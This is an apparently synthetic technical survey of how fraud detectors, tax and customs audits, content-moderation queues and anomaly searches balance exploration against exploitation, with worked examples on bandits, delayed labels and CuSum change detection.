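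Their method, adaptive bin sampling, sorts the returns into bins of similar predicted risk. For each audit it picks a bin at random, with riskier bins more likely, and then a random return within that bin. It knows the probability of every choice, so it can weight each result by one divided by that probability, the correction that also works for FHTAGN's checks. The table compares it with three alternatives:

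| Method | Tax recovered | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the highest predicted amount | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Epsilon-greedy | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Random audits | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

The bias is how far the average estimate was from the truth, and the spread is the standard deviation of the estimates across runs. The differences in revenue among the first three methods were within the margin of error.

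Adaptive bin sampling removes the bias, but its estimate for any one year has a typical error of about 31% from bias and spread combined, compared with 19% for always taking the highest amount and 10% for epsilon-greedy. Its advantage appears over several years. If the yearly errors were independent, averaging nine of them would cut the 31% to about 10%, while the 16.4% bias from always taking the highest amount would remain. Henderson and colleagues add that government agencies often need provably unbiased estimates, which rules out the other two targeted methods.

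A method based on upper confidence bounds audited more high earners than simple exploitation did but recovered no more money. The model's errors were larger for high earners, partly because it had fewer examples of them, so their uncertainty bonus was larger too. Some of that uncertainty was probably noise that further audits would not remove.

Exploration also burdens honest people. About 53% of the random audits led to a change of less than $200, compared with 37% of the audits that targeted the highest amounts.

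### Why the results differ

The experiments gave exploration very different chances of finding anything. The table assumes random exploratory checks and uses each dataset's average volume and fraud rate:

| Test | Exploratory checks a week | Share of inputs that are bad | Bad inputs they would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 35 | 0.2% | 1 every 14 weeks |
| Customs, country M | 20 | 1.64% | 1 every 3 weeks |
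| Customs, country N | 74 | 4.12% | 3 a week |
| Customs, country T | 160 | 8.16% | 13 a week |

The card-fraud test lasted less than nine weeks, so random exploration would probably not have found a single fraud. In country T, exploration at the same rate would have found about 13 in the first week. The payment service resembles the card-fraud test, but its fraud is even rarer, so five random checks a day would be a poor use of its inspections.

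Whether exploration helps also depends on the length of the test and how quickly the data change. Exploration worsens results at first and improves them later, but only if there is something new to learn. The tests of Carcillo and colleagues lasted 60 days, the recording used by Soemers and colleagues lasted two days, and the data of Marfaing and Garcia did not change. The customs records cover years, and exploration helped most in the country where trade patterns shifted most clearly.

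Exploration does not always help, even over a long test. In a simulation using nine years of tax returns, always auditing the returns with the highest predicted amounts recovered as much money as any other method. Henderson and colleagues suggest that each year's returns were varied enough to provide some exploration by accident. The simulated agency also chose returns at random for its first two years, which gave it a broad set of examples to start from.

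The results can also depend on how researchers measure performance. Marfaing and Garcia counted frauds from the first inspection, so the frauds missed during early exploration weighed heavily. Kim and colleagues compared averages after the system had been running for some time, when most of the early losses were past. The relevant figure for an operator is the total over the whole period plus the value of having a better model at the end.

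### What replayed records leave out

All these tests replay past data or use simulations, and past data have selective labels. If a payment was fraudulent but nobody inspected it or complained about it, the records list it as genuine. An exploratory strategy that picked that payment would get no credit for finding the fraud and would train its model on a wrong label. The card-fraud results could therefore understate the value of exploration, especially for frauds that earlier systems missed.

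Carcillo and colleagues had a related problem when they tried to measure how much money their method would save. They could not tell from the records whether Worldline's own system or a cardholder's complaint first revealed a fraud. They could therefore estimate how much fraud their method would have caught earlier than Worldline did, but not how much it would have caught later.

Missing labels are not a problem in the customs and tax data, because officers inspected nearly every import and the IRS chose the tax returns at random. However, importers knew that officers checked almost everything, so if an office really cut its inspections to 10%, some honest importers might start to cheat and known fraudsters might change their methods. The tax data contain only about 15,000 returns a year, and Henderson and colleagues warn that accidental exploration may not be enough with a larger population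 and a larger budget. Auditors may also miss some evasion by people with very high incomes.

Soemers and colleagues could observe every outcome in their simulator, and the simulated fraudsters reacted to the detection system. But the researchers generated the scenarios first and then ran every method on the same recordings, so in most tests the fraudsters were avoiding a different system from the one being tested. The researchers used fixed recordings so that no method would look better just because it faced easier fraudsters.

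### Labels that arrive late

Card companies first receive investigators' labels for a small number of alerts, while labels for the vast majority of transactions arrive later, according to Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*. Soemers and colleagues give seven days as a reasonable wait, after which a company can treat a payment as genuine if the cardholder has not reported it. The company therefore has alarm-only feedback on the day of the payment and something close to full feedback a week later.

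Cardholders' reports reduce the value of exploration for card fraud. If the payment service misses ten gift-card frauds a day and cardholders report them after a week, the service loses about 70 payments before it learns of the problem. Five random checks a day would take about 200 days on average to find the first fraud. Exploration is worthwhile only if it can find a fraud before the victims do, or if they fail to notice. A customs office gets no such reports, because underpaid duty doesn't appear on anyone's bank statement. This may be another reason exploration helped more in customs.

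Automatic blocking can remove the late labels. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, a research agenda from the travel company Booking.com, that a blocked transaction produces no later report of fraud. Unless someone investigates it, the company never learns whether the customer was honest. A company can get this information by letting through a control group of suspicious transactions, but it loses money on the frauds among them.

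Early and late labels also describe different transactions. The early ones come from recent alerts, while the late ones cover ordinary payments but are at least several days old. In a test on card payments, Carcillo and colleagues trained one model on each kind of label and averaged the two scores. The model trained on recent alerts responds faster to new frauds, and the other makes the combined score reflect ordinary behaviour as well.

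Delayed results also make it more important to vary the inspections. The simulated tax agency had to choose all 600 audits before it saw any results. If it had devoted 60 of them to one unfamiliar kind of return, it could not have stopped after the first five, even if those had been enough to assess that kind.

### Reviewers with a queue

A fixed daily limit is a simplification, because in practice cases pile up. Content moderation, the removal of harmful posts from social platforms, is an extreme example. Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or about 4 million posts per reviewer each month. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) study a system that decides whether to keep or remove each post, whether to send it to reviewers, and which waiting post they should see next. Each review labels the post as harmful or not.

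Most earlier research on delayed feedback assumes that the delay does not depend on the learner's choices. Here it does, because every post that the system sends for review lengthens the queue. A burst of exploration can therefore delay the labels it was meant to collect.

Platforms commonly use two fixed thresholds on a post's expected harm. They keep posts below the lower one, remove those above the higher one and send the rest to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng identify two faults in this rule. The first is that the average harm does not show how much a review would help. Suppose every type A post is slightly beneficial, with a harm of −0.1 an hour. Nine in ten type B posts have a harm of −1 and one in ten has a harm of 5, so the average is −0.4. Type A's average is closer to zero, so its posts are more likely to go to reviewers, but reviewing them changes nothing. If the system keeps every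 type B post, the harmful ones add an average of 0.5 an hour of harm per type B post, which prompt reviews would prevent.

The other fault is that fixed thresholds ignore the queue. Too many posts go to reviewers in a busy period and too few in a quiet one. The rule that Lykouris and Weng propose compares two quantities:

1. The expected loss if the system handles the post without a reviewer, over the time the post would remain in circulation.
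2. The number of posts of the same type already waiting, which measures the delay that one more would cause.

The system sends a post to a reviewer if the post's expected loss, multiplied by a weight, is greater than the number of posts waiting for review. A type B post that circulates for ten hours has an expected loss of 5, so with a weight of 1 the system sends it only while fewer than five posts are waiting.

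If posts circulate for up to L periods, the loss from relying only on the program or only on people grows in proportion to L. Under the new rule, the loss grows as the square root of L, which is the slowest growth any deterministic rule can achieve. When L is 100, these growth terms are 100 and 10, ignoring constant factors.

When the system does not know how harmful each type of post is, it has to explore. Lykouris and Weng show that optimism, the idea behind upper confidence bounds, is not enough here. An optimistic rule sends a post for review if the review might prevent enough harm from that post, but it does not account for how the label could also correct the system's treatment of every later post of the same type. They therefore add a separate queue for posts whose labels would be most useful for classification. Reviewers handle this queue first, but it never holds more than one post,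 so exploration cannot use up their time. The payment service could do something similar by keeping one exploratory case open at a time instead of setting a daily quota. It would then explore more slowly whenever investigations took longer.

The analysis assumes that reviewers always judge a post correctly. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a similar problem for a language model that can either answer a question or pass it to one of a limited number of experts. The system learns when to involve an expert using feedback that arrives late and covers only the questions it passed on. The penalty for calling an expert changes with how busy the experts are.

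### A system in use at Amazon

Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system that Amazon uses to decide whether to pass an order or send it to an investigator. It combines the scores of several fraud detectors and sets the threshold by the expected profit from each choice. The service should investigate an order if its chance of fraud is above

1 − (v × d − c) / (v × (m + d) + f)

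where v is the price, m the profit margin, d the share of the price lost to a fraud, c the cost of an investigation and f the cost of annoying an honest customer. With a margin of 10%, a loss of 90%, an investigation cost of $5 and an annoyance cost of $10, the threshold is 33% for a $50 order and 13% for a $500 order. A company with too few investigators could raise c to reflect the shortage. At $50 an investigation, the threshold for the $500 order rises to 22%. Butler and colleagues calculate a range of good settings in advance, so that the company can switch between them when the number of investigators changes.

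FraudFox adapts by giving some labels more weight than others. Recent labels count more because fraud changes. Labels close to the investigation threshold also count more, because Butler and colleagues find that fraudsters probe a system and then place orders just below its threshold. The weight falls exponentially with distance from the threshold. For example, if it falls to 37% of its maximum at a distance of 0.1, it falls to 5% at 0.3.

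This is a sensible defence against fraudsters who test the threshold, but it would respond slowly to a fraud that the detectors rate as perfectly safe. Even after cardholders reported the gift-card fraud, each report would have little effect because the transaction's score was so far from the threshold. Butler and colleagues report a visible fall in fraud losses after the system went into use, but they compare having the system with not having it, so their result does not show whether a few exploratory investigations would have reduced losses further.

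## When no deliberate exploration is needed

A greedy learner always takes the option that its current estimates rank highest. Greedy inspection did well in the card-fraud tests, where random exploration made results worse, but failed at the customs office of country T. How much a greedy learner finds out depends largely on its inputs. If they vary enough, its greedy choices can supply all the data it needs.

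Greedy choice also has an ethical appeal. Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, note that exploration sacrifices one person's interests for the possible benefit of later people, for example when a doctor gives a patient the drug that currently looks worse. A payment service does this in a small way when it holds a payment it believes is genuine. Kannan and colleagues add that not exploring can also be unfair. If police record crime mainly where officers already patrol, a program that learns from those records may keep sending officers to the same places.

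### How varied inputs replace exploration

Kannan and colleagues study problems in which a list of numbers describes each option and the option's expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The learner has to estimate the weights from its past results.

The insurer got stuck because it investigated only claims scoring 1 on both characteristics. Suppose the chance of fraud is 0.3 times the first score plus 0.3 times the second, but the insurer believes the weights are 0.4 and 0.2. It correctly predicts a 60% chance of fraud for those claims.

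Now suppose that no claim scores 1 on both. On some days the most suspicious claim scores 1 and 0.2, and on other days 0.3 and 1. The insurer predicts fraud in 44% of the (1, 0.2) claims and 32% of the (0.3, 1) claims. Over many investigations it finds fraud in 36% and 39% of them, respectively. Only weights of 0.3 and 0.3 fit both results, so the insurer corrects its mistake even though it always investigates the claim it thinks is riskiest.

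Kannan and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their setting, an opponent may choose the numbers that describe every option, but random noise then shifts each number slightly. If all options share one set of weights, the greedy learner needs no initial data, and its regret over T rounds grows at most roughly as the square root of T. This bound is inversely proportional to the square of the noise's standard deviation, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the bound.

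A greedy learner needs more help when each option has its own weights. Suppose two options are each described by one number, about 1 for option 1 and 0.9 for option 2. Each option's average reward equals its number, and individual rewards vary randomly by about 1 either way. After 100 tries of each, the learner might by bad luck estimate that option 1's average reward is only 0.85 times its number. It then expects 0.85 from option 1 and 0.9 from option 2, so it chooses option 2.

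If the numbers vary by about 0.1 from round to round, option 1 still looks better in about a third of the rounds, and the new results correct the estimate. If they vary by only 0.005, option 1 almost never looks better, so the estimate stays wrong. Kannan and colleagues use a similar example to prove that the learner needs a warm start, meaning some results for every option before it begins, and that the warm start must be larger when the noise is smaller. They also prove that a warm start of a certain size is enough. That size doesn't grow with the length of the run, but halving the noise multiplies it by about 4,000.

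Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove a stronger result for two options under a stricter condition. Whatever the learner currently believes, the inputs for which each option looks best must vary in every direction. The greedy learner's regret then grows only logarithmically with T, the best rate any method can achieve. With more options, or without that condition, the greedy learner succeeds only with some probability, which rises with less noise and more initial data.

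Bastani and colleagues also cite an empirical comparison by Bietti and others, in which the greedy method beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. *Structured Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) extends the theory to problems where the weights have a known structure.

### Why fraud detection rarely meets the conditions

Bastani and colleagues' condition fails if the model includes a constant term, a number that is the same for every input, because its weight can make one option look best for every input. A fraud model needs a constant term because almost every payment is genuine, whatever its details. Greedy choice had the lowest regret of any method in their simulations, but it did very poorly on average when they added a constant term.

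Their condition also implies that each option must look best for at least a fixed share of the inputs, whatever the learner's current estimates are. The main term of their regret bound grows at least as fast as the inverse square of that share. The payment service flags about 1% of requests, and a share that small would multiply the bound by at least 10,000.

Both theories also assume that the learner sees a result whichever option it takes, whereas a detector gets no feedback on a request it lets through. The version with shared weights better fits a service that ranks the day's requests under one model and inspects the top 100, because each request is then an option. But the inspected requests must still vary enough for the model to learn those weights.

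The gift-card fraud shows how that can fail. Suppose the service inspects any payment with a predicted fraud risk above 2%. For gift cards, its model predicts 0.5% plus one percentage point for every €100. If all the cards cost less than €50, the prediction never exceeds 1%, so the service gets no labels for gift cards, however varied the other payments are. If customers also bought cards for up to €300, the service would inspect those above €150. Finding fraud in 10% of them would show that the model's predictions for gift cards are too low, and the corrected model would probably flag small ones too. This works only if small and large cards have similar fraud rates.

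A warm start requires past examples, and a new kind of fraud has none. The theory of Kannan and colleagues also assumes that noise shifts the opponent's choices after the opponent makes them, but a thief can set the shop, amount and time exactly, and can repeat a payment that got through.

Bastani and colleagues found a medical parallel in data on warfarin, a blood thinner that doctors must dose carefully. The greedy learner never gave anyone the high dose, yet it made the fewest mistakes of any method because very few patients needed that dose. They expect that other methods would overtake it in a longer run, and that it would do badly if errors on high-dose patients counted more than other errors. A similar imbalance exists at the payment service, where a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm.

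The Greedy-First safeguard starts with greedy choices and keeps checking whether the inputs assigned to each option vary enough in every direction. If they don't, it switches to a method with forced exploration. In two sets of 1,000 simulated runs with a constant term, it switched 69 and 139 times and had the lowest regret in both sets.

The payment service could run the same check on its inspected requests. If none of them was a gift-card purchase, the variation in that direction would be zero, and the service would know to inspect a few of them. However, a model with many rare features would trigger the check almost constantly, and the check cannot detect a kind of payment that the model's features do not distinguish.

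### Showing the analyst the top-ranked item

Greedy choice has a better record at a different task, finding as many anomalies as possible in a fixed collection. *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2017) applies a method called Active Anomaly Discovery to an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that split the data at random until each item is alone. Unusual items end up alone after fewer splits, so a short path through the trees means a high anomaly score.

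The method treats each region that the trees create as a small detector with its own weight, and it repeats the following steps until the inspections run out:

1. It scores every item, starting with equal weights for all regions.
2. It shows the analyst the item with the highest score.
3. The analyst labels the item as an anomaly or as normal.
4. It adjusts the weights so that labelled anomalies score above a cut-off near the top of the ranking and labelled normal items score below it. A penalty keeps the weights from moving too far from their starting values.

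When an expert reviews the highest-scoring items, the model learns mostly from false alarms, because confirmed anomalies already have high scores. *Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries* (2019) describes a version of this method for astronomy in which the model changes only when the expert rejects an item.

The method has no exploration step, but one setting affects how widely it searches. This setting ties labelled items to the previous ranking. According to the 2017 paper by Das and colleagues, a very high value keeps the search in regions where it has already found anomalies.

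### Why the top item is also informative

Das, Islam and colleagues (2019) argue in *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* that the item most likely to be an anomaly is also one of those the model is least sure about. In most classification problems, the highest-scoring items are not the least certain, but anomalies are so rare that the boundary between them and normal items lies near the top of the ranking. Inspecting the top item therefore gives the best chance of finding an anomaly and also helps the model learn.

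They support this with a simplified calculation. If a share p of the top-ranked items are anomalies, the analyst needs about 3/p labels for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. When 8% of the top items are anomalies, as with the payment service's alarms, that takes about 37 labels. If the analyst instead inspects items at random and one in 1,000 is an anomaly, it takes about 3,000. The calculation assumes that all the anomalies cluster around one direction in the space of scores, so it does not cover a second kind of anomaly that the detector ranks as normal.

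### Gains over unguided ranking

Das and colleagues tested the method on ten public datasets. The table shows the four smaller ones, where the analyst could inspect 300 items:

| Dataset | Items | Anomalies | Share inspected | Anomalies that random inspection would find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 1,920 | 29 | 16% | 5 |
| Thyroid | 3,251 | 73 | 9% | 7 |
| Cardiotocography | 1,700 | 45 | 18% | 8 |
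| Yeast | 1,191 | 55 | 25% | 14 |

Using the analyst's answers helped most on the thyroid data, where it found up to 250% more anomalies than an isolation forest that ignored them. On the abalone data, it found 40–60% more in the early inspections. Starting with random weights instead of equal ones wasted inspections on the search for the first few anomalies.

These tests favor the method. The answers came from the datasets' labels, so the analyst never made a mistake, and the inspections covered between 9% and 25% of the items, whereas the payment service can inspect only 1%.

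Das and colleagues also tested showing the analyst three of the ten top-ranked items at a time, chosen from different regions. On most datasets, the analyst saw more kinds of anomaly in each batch than with the top three, or with three drawn at random from the top ten. The total number of anomalies found was about the same as with greedy choice. None of these methods showed the analyst items ranked below the top ten.

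In 2018, Siddiqui and others published a method that uses the same trees and also selects the top-ranked item for labeling, but updates the weights incrementally after each label. Das and colleagues found no fundamental difference in performance between that method and their own.

### Searching the sky

Astronomers have used the approach on much larger collections. *SNAD* (Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that searches for rare objects in recordings of the changing brightness of stars and galaxies. In one search, Active Anomaly Discovery ranked about 26.5 million recordings, and the astronomers inspected 2,100 of the highest-ranked. They found 104 objects that looked like supernovae (exploding stars), of which 57 were new to the catalogues.

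Another search gave the method a warm start with eight confirmed superluminous supernovae, an unusually bright and rare type. The astronomers examined 120 of about 14 million objects and found eight candidates, two of them previously unreported.

About 5% of the items the astronomers inspected in the first search and 7% in the second were what they wanted. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues do not compare these searches with an unguided ranking or with a version that explores, so the figures show that greedy search can be productive but not that it is the best method. Nobody knows how many supernovae remain among the uninspected recordings.

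Most of the wasted effort came from faults in the images, known as artefacts. They made up 68% of the outliers in an earlier search without feedback. Feedback alone could not remove them quickly, because they are varied and appear in many parts of the data. The team therefore trained a separate program to recognise artefacts and gave its score to the detector as an extra feature. *Real-bogus scores for active anomaly detection* (2024) reports that adding the score made a difference of only a couple of percent in a region with few artefacts.

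### A bandit for several kinds of anomaly

A greedy search may keep returning to the first kind of anomaly it finds. Ding and others (2019) designed a bandit method to avoid this in networks, such as accounts linked by payments. As Bouneffouf and Rish describe it, the method, like Active Anomaly Discovery, aims to show an expert as many true anomalies as possible within a fixed number of queries. It learns from each account's features and links, and deliberately explores anomalies of different types.

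Exploration has a clearer purpose when there are several types of anomaly, because confirming ten of one type may reveal nothing about another. Bouneffouf and Rish do not report how much exploration added, so it is unclear whether it beats greedy search. In Das and colleagues' experiments, the most varied method only matched greedy search.

### A fixed collection and an endless stream

Greedy search suits a fixed collection partly because the analyst never inspects the same item twice, so the next group of high-scoring items rises to the top once the first is done. An item that ranks low today also stays in the archive and can move up later. On a stream, new high-scoring inputs arrive every day, so the payment service's staff never finish their alarms, and they can't go back to inspect a fraud that passes.

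Das and colleagues also adapted their method to streams, and report that this version was competitive with the one that had all the data from the start. The streaming version allows 20 inspections per window of data and keeps only the highest-scoring uninspected items in memory. It therefore permanently discards an anomaly that scores as normal on arrival, even if a later label would have raised its score.

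The value of exploration also depends on whether a discovery can be used again. Suppose the payment service moves one inspection from an alarm, which had an 8.3% chance of being a fraud, to a random request that raised no alarm. If there are ten gift-card frauds a day, the random request has about a 0.1% chance of being one of them. If that one example is enough for the detector to flag all later cases, inspecting them takes ten inspections a day away from other alarms, and the service catches about 9.2 more frauds a day overall.

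The random check is therefore worth about 0.0093 frauds for each day that the gift-card fraud would otherwise have continued unnoticed, so it breaks even after about nine days. By then, cardholders would probably have reported the fraud. If the fraud happens only once a day, the chance of finding it and the daily gain from finding it are both a tenth as large, and the check takes about 900 days to break even.

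A fixed collection receives no new items, so a discovery can only help find anomalies already in it. With ten hidden anomalies among 10,000 items, the random check would gain 0.0093 anomalies on average and lose 0.083, about nine times as much, so greedy inspection is better. Exploration would be worthwhile only if the hidden group had at least 30 members and enough inspections remained to check them all.

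## Noticing that normal behaviour has changed

A payment service's customers change their habits over time, unlike the items in a fixed collection. The service has to detect these changes from the same stream of payments that it checks against its model of normal behaviour. Statisticians call the general problem quickest change detection.

### Adding up small surprises

The first methods for detecting change came from factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, according to *Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026). Walter Shewhart's rule raised an alarm the first time a measurement fell outside fixed limits. It ignored all earlier measurements, so it could take a long time to detect a small change. E. S. Page later proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements, in a test now called the cumulative sum, or CuSum.

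The payment service could apply this test to its daily number of alarms, which averages 109 and has a standard deviation of about 10. Suppose it wants to notice a lasting rise of one standard deviation, to 119 a day. Each day, the test does the following:

1. It measures how many standard deviations the day's count lies above 109.
2. It subtracts 0.5. For bell-shaped data and a shift of one standard deviation, the result is the logarithm of how much likelier the count is under an average of 119 than under an average of 109.
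3. It adds the result to a running sum, and resets the sum to zero if it goes negative.
4. It raises a drift alarm, a warning about the model and not about any one input, if the sum passes a threshold, here 5.

On ordinary days the test adds −0.5 on average, which keeps the sum near zero. After the rise it adds +0.5 on average, so the sum climbs. The table shows two runs of nine days, one with a single busy day and one with a lasting rise:

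| Day | Alarms (one busy day) | Sum | Alarms (lasting rise) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151 | 3.7 | 118 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 108 | 3.1 | 123 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 113 | 3.0 | 112 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 102 | 1.8 | 125 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 111 | 1.5 | 116 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 112 | 1.3 | 127 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 104 | 0.3 | 115 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 115 | 0.4 | 121 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 106 | 0 | 120 | 5.1 |

The busy day, perhaps a holiday sale, is 4.2 standard deviations above average. Shewhart's rule with a limit of 3 would flag it at once, but the sum never reaches 5 and is back at zero by day 9. In the second run, no day is more than 1.8 standard deviations above average, so Shewhart's rule flags nothing, but the sum passes 5 on day 9. A service that runs both can treat one large deviation as an outlier to inspect, and a build-up of small ones as a sign that its model may no longer fit.

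A single large outlier can still set off the cumulative sum. For example, a day with 165 alarms would add 5.1, which is enough. The service could cap what any one day adds, perhaps at 2, so that at least three days have to contribute. But it would then notice a very large real change two days later.

The sum also can't separate a new kind of customer from a wave of thefts, so staff would have to inspect some of the extra alarms before letting the model learn from them.

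### Detection delay and time between false alarms

The detection delay is the time from the change to the drift alarm. The average run length is the average time until a drift alarm when nothing has changed. Changing the threshold to shorten the delay also shortens the average run length, so false alarms become more frequent.

With a threshold of b, the average run length is at least e^b. The delay is roughly b divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much information each observation carries about the change. For Gaussian data, this divergence is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations, or 0.5 in the example.

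| Threshold | Guaranteed average time between false alarms | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 days | 6 days |
| 5 | 148 days | 10 days |
| 7 | 3 years | 14 days |
| 9 | 22 years | 18 days |

Raising the threshold by 2 multiplies the guaranteed interval by about seven but adds only four days to the delay. The guarantee is conservative, and Halme and Koivunen note that operators usually find the true interval by simulation.

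Shewhart's rule with a limit of 3 would raise a false alarm every 741 days on average and take about 44 days to notice the rise to 119. A cumulative sum that guarantees the same average time between false alarms takes about 13 days. According to Halme and Koivunen, George Moustakides proved that no test with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than the cumulative sum. His proof requires independent observations and a test designed for the change that actually happens. If the size of the change is unknown, people often calculate a sum for every plausible size and use the largest sum.

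Small changes take much longer to detect. If the number of alarms rose by half a standard deviation, to 114 a day, each day's count would provide a quarter as much information as it would after a rise of one standard deviation. A test designed for the smaller rise would need about 40 days to detect it at a threshold of 5.

Running many tests at once also slows detection. If the service ran a separate test for each of 1,000 shops at a threshold of 5, the guarantee would allow nearly seven false drift alarms a day. To guarantee no more than one every 148 days across all the shops, it would have to raise the threshold to 11.9, which would increase the delay for each shop to about 24 days.

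### Discarding, reweighting and relearning

After a drift alarm, the simplest response is to discard the data from before the change and relearn from the rest. The last time the running sum was zero is the test's estimate of when the change began. In the lasting-rise run, that was just before day 1, so the service could keep all nine days of data.

Relearning makes the estimate of normal behaviour less precise. An average of nine days has a typical error of 0.33 standard deviations, compared with 0.03 for an average of 1,000 days. After a false drift alarm, the service loses that precision with no benefit.

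The service could also skip the test and reweight old data continuously, either by averaging only a recent window or by multiplying the weight of all earlier data by a factor such as 0.99 whenever a new input arrives. Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits*, call restarting after an alarm an active method and reweighting a passive one. Active methods suit sudden changes, while passive ones adapt smoothly.

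The two approaches correspond to different step sizes: the shrinking steps of an ordinary average, and the constant step of a fixed weight, which is 1/100 here. The table gives the typical error of each rule, in standard deviations, if the true centre jumps by one standard deviation after 10,000 inputs:

| Rule | Before the jump | 100 inputs after | 1,000 inputs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decreasing steps (ordinary average) | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
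| Constant step of 1/100 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Decreasing steps, restarted at the jump | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The restarted average does best on every measure, but the table assumes that it restarts exactly at the jump. In practice it restarts after the detection delay, and if the test misses the change, the service gets the results in the first row. The constant step is less precise in quiet periods but doesn't depend on a test.

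Restarting would also help FADO, whose steps shrink with every alarm. Resetting its alarm count to zero would let it learn a shift as quickly as it did when new, without the constant step that Pelckmans used in the video test. However, bad inputs can move a model most easily while it is learning fast, as it does after a restart, so relearning from inspected inputs would be safer.

### When a settled learner cannot see the change

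The payment service can count its alarms every day without extra work, but a bandit learner gets no information about the options it has stopped choosing unless it tries them again.

In the two-option problem, option 1 always gives a reward of 0.5 and option 2 gives 0.75 on average. A learner that uses the full upper confidence bound formula, in which the bonus also rises slowly over time, soon favours option 2. After 10,000 rounds it tries option 1 about once in 200 rounds, and after 100,000 rounds about once in 2,300. If option 1 then starts giving 1 every time, the rewards from option 2 don't change, so the learner could miss out on 0.25 a round for more than 2,000 rounds before it tries option 1 again.

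In *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025) explain that a learner keeps its regret low by neglecting poor options, and so collects too few results to notice when one of them improves. They study problems in which rewards stay the same between sudden changes. They measure regret against the best option in each period, which is a stricter standard than the best fixed option.

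One remedy adds regular exploration and a change test to an ordinary bandit algorithm. The learner tries every option at a small fixed rate, regardless of its current estimates, while the test monitors each option's rewards. If the test signals a change in any option, the learner discards all its results and starts again.

The best rate of forced exploration balances two costs. Suppose there are A options, T rounds and N changes, and the learner spends a share α of its rounds on forced exploration:

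1. Exploration takes αT rounds.
2. To detect a change while keeping false alarms rare over the whole run, the test needs about log T results from the option that changed. Forced exploration supplies one result per option every A/α rounds, so each change goes unnoticed for about (A/α) log T rounds.
3. The total cost is αT + N(A/α) log T, which is lowest when α = √(A × N × log T / T).

The calculation has the same form as the one for random checks on requests that raised no alarm. With two options, four changes and 100,000 rounds, the exploration rate is 3%. Ignoring constant factors, exploration takes about 3,000 rounds, and the four detection delays of about 760 rounds each take another 3,000.

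Huang and colleagues prove that regret at this rate grows roughly as √(A × N × T × log T). No method's worst-case regret can grow more slowly than √(A × N × T), so a better method could reduce it by at most a factor of √(log T), or about 3.4 over 100,000 rounds.

Without forced exploration, the delay and the regret would both grow in proportion to T. The exploration rate falls as T grows if the number of changes, N, stays the same. If changes keep coming at a steady pace, N grows with T and the rate never falls towards zero.

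### Exploring less

To use the formula for the best rate, the learner must know N, the number of changes, in advance. Huang and colleagues avoid this by starting with the rate for one change and raising it after each drift alarm, and regret still grows at the same speed. In the example above, the rate would start at 1.5% and reach 3.4% after the fourth alarm.

Li and colleagues instead reduce exploration during quiet periods. After each drift alarm, their learner tries every option once in sessions spaced further and further apart. With two options and one choice of settings, the first four sessions begin 25, 225, 625 and 1,225 rounds after the alarm. By round 10,000 there have been ten sessions, or 20 exploratory rounds. The learner therefore notices a change more slowly after a long quiet period than after a short one, but the exploration it saved during the quiet period makes up for the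 delay. The extra regret from exploration and delay grows at nearly the best possible rate, even though the learner doesn't know in advance how many changes will come.

The method of Li and colleagues also covers options that keep changing state whether or not the learner chooses them. Such options make false drift alarms more likely, because a change test can flag a routine move between states as a real change. For example, a shop that is busy at weekends would look as if it changed every Saturday. In simulations, the method performed almost as well as a version that knew exactly when to restart, and it consistently beat learners that had no way of handling change.

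These guarantees have conditions. Huang and colleagues assume that changes in a run of T rounds are at least about √(T log T) rounds apart, which is some 1,070 rounds when T is 100,000. In their simulations, the method still worked well when changes came closer together, because after missing some changes it caught later ones. A theoretical guarantee can also be of little practical use. Huang and colleagues cite a finding that the change test in MASTER, an earlier general-purpose method, never raises an alarm in runs of fewer than 143 billion rounds.

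In some problems, a learner can detect changes without forced exploration. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) studies a controller that has to learn how a system responds while steering it. When the controller works well, only random noise remains in the system's output, so output above the usual noise level shows that the system has changed. The controller explores in one block after each restart, then uses data from ordinary operation to detect the next change. Its regret grows with the logarithm of the run's length instead of the square root, but only for a restricted class of changes that show up in the output.

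The payment service faces both kinds of change. If customers adopt a new way of paying that the model flags as unusual, the number of alarms rises, and the service can notice the change without searching for it. The gift-card fraud does not change the number of alarms, so the service still depends on random checks and cardholders' reports to detect it.

### Choosing which streams to watch

Some detectors can watch only a few of their many streams at a time, so they have to choose which to watch without knowing where a change will occur. Halme and Koivunen describe a simple rule for a detector that can watch one stream at a time. The detector follows a stream until that stream's cumulative sum returns to zero, then moves to the next, and it raises a drift alarm if the sum reaches the threshold. With the test above, it leaves an unchanged stream after one reading about 69% of the time, so it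 spends little time on most streams. The rule achieves the shortest possible delay in the limit of very rare false alarms.

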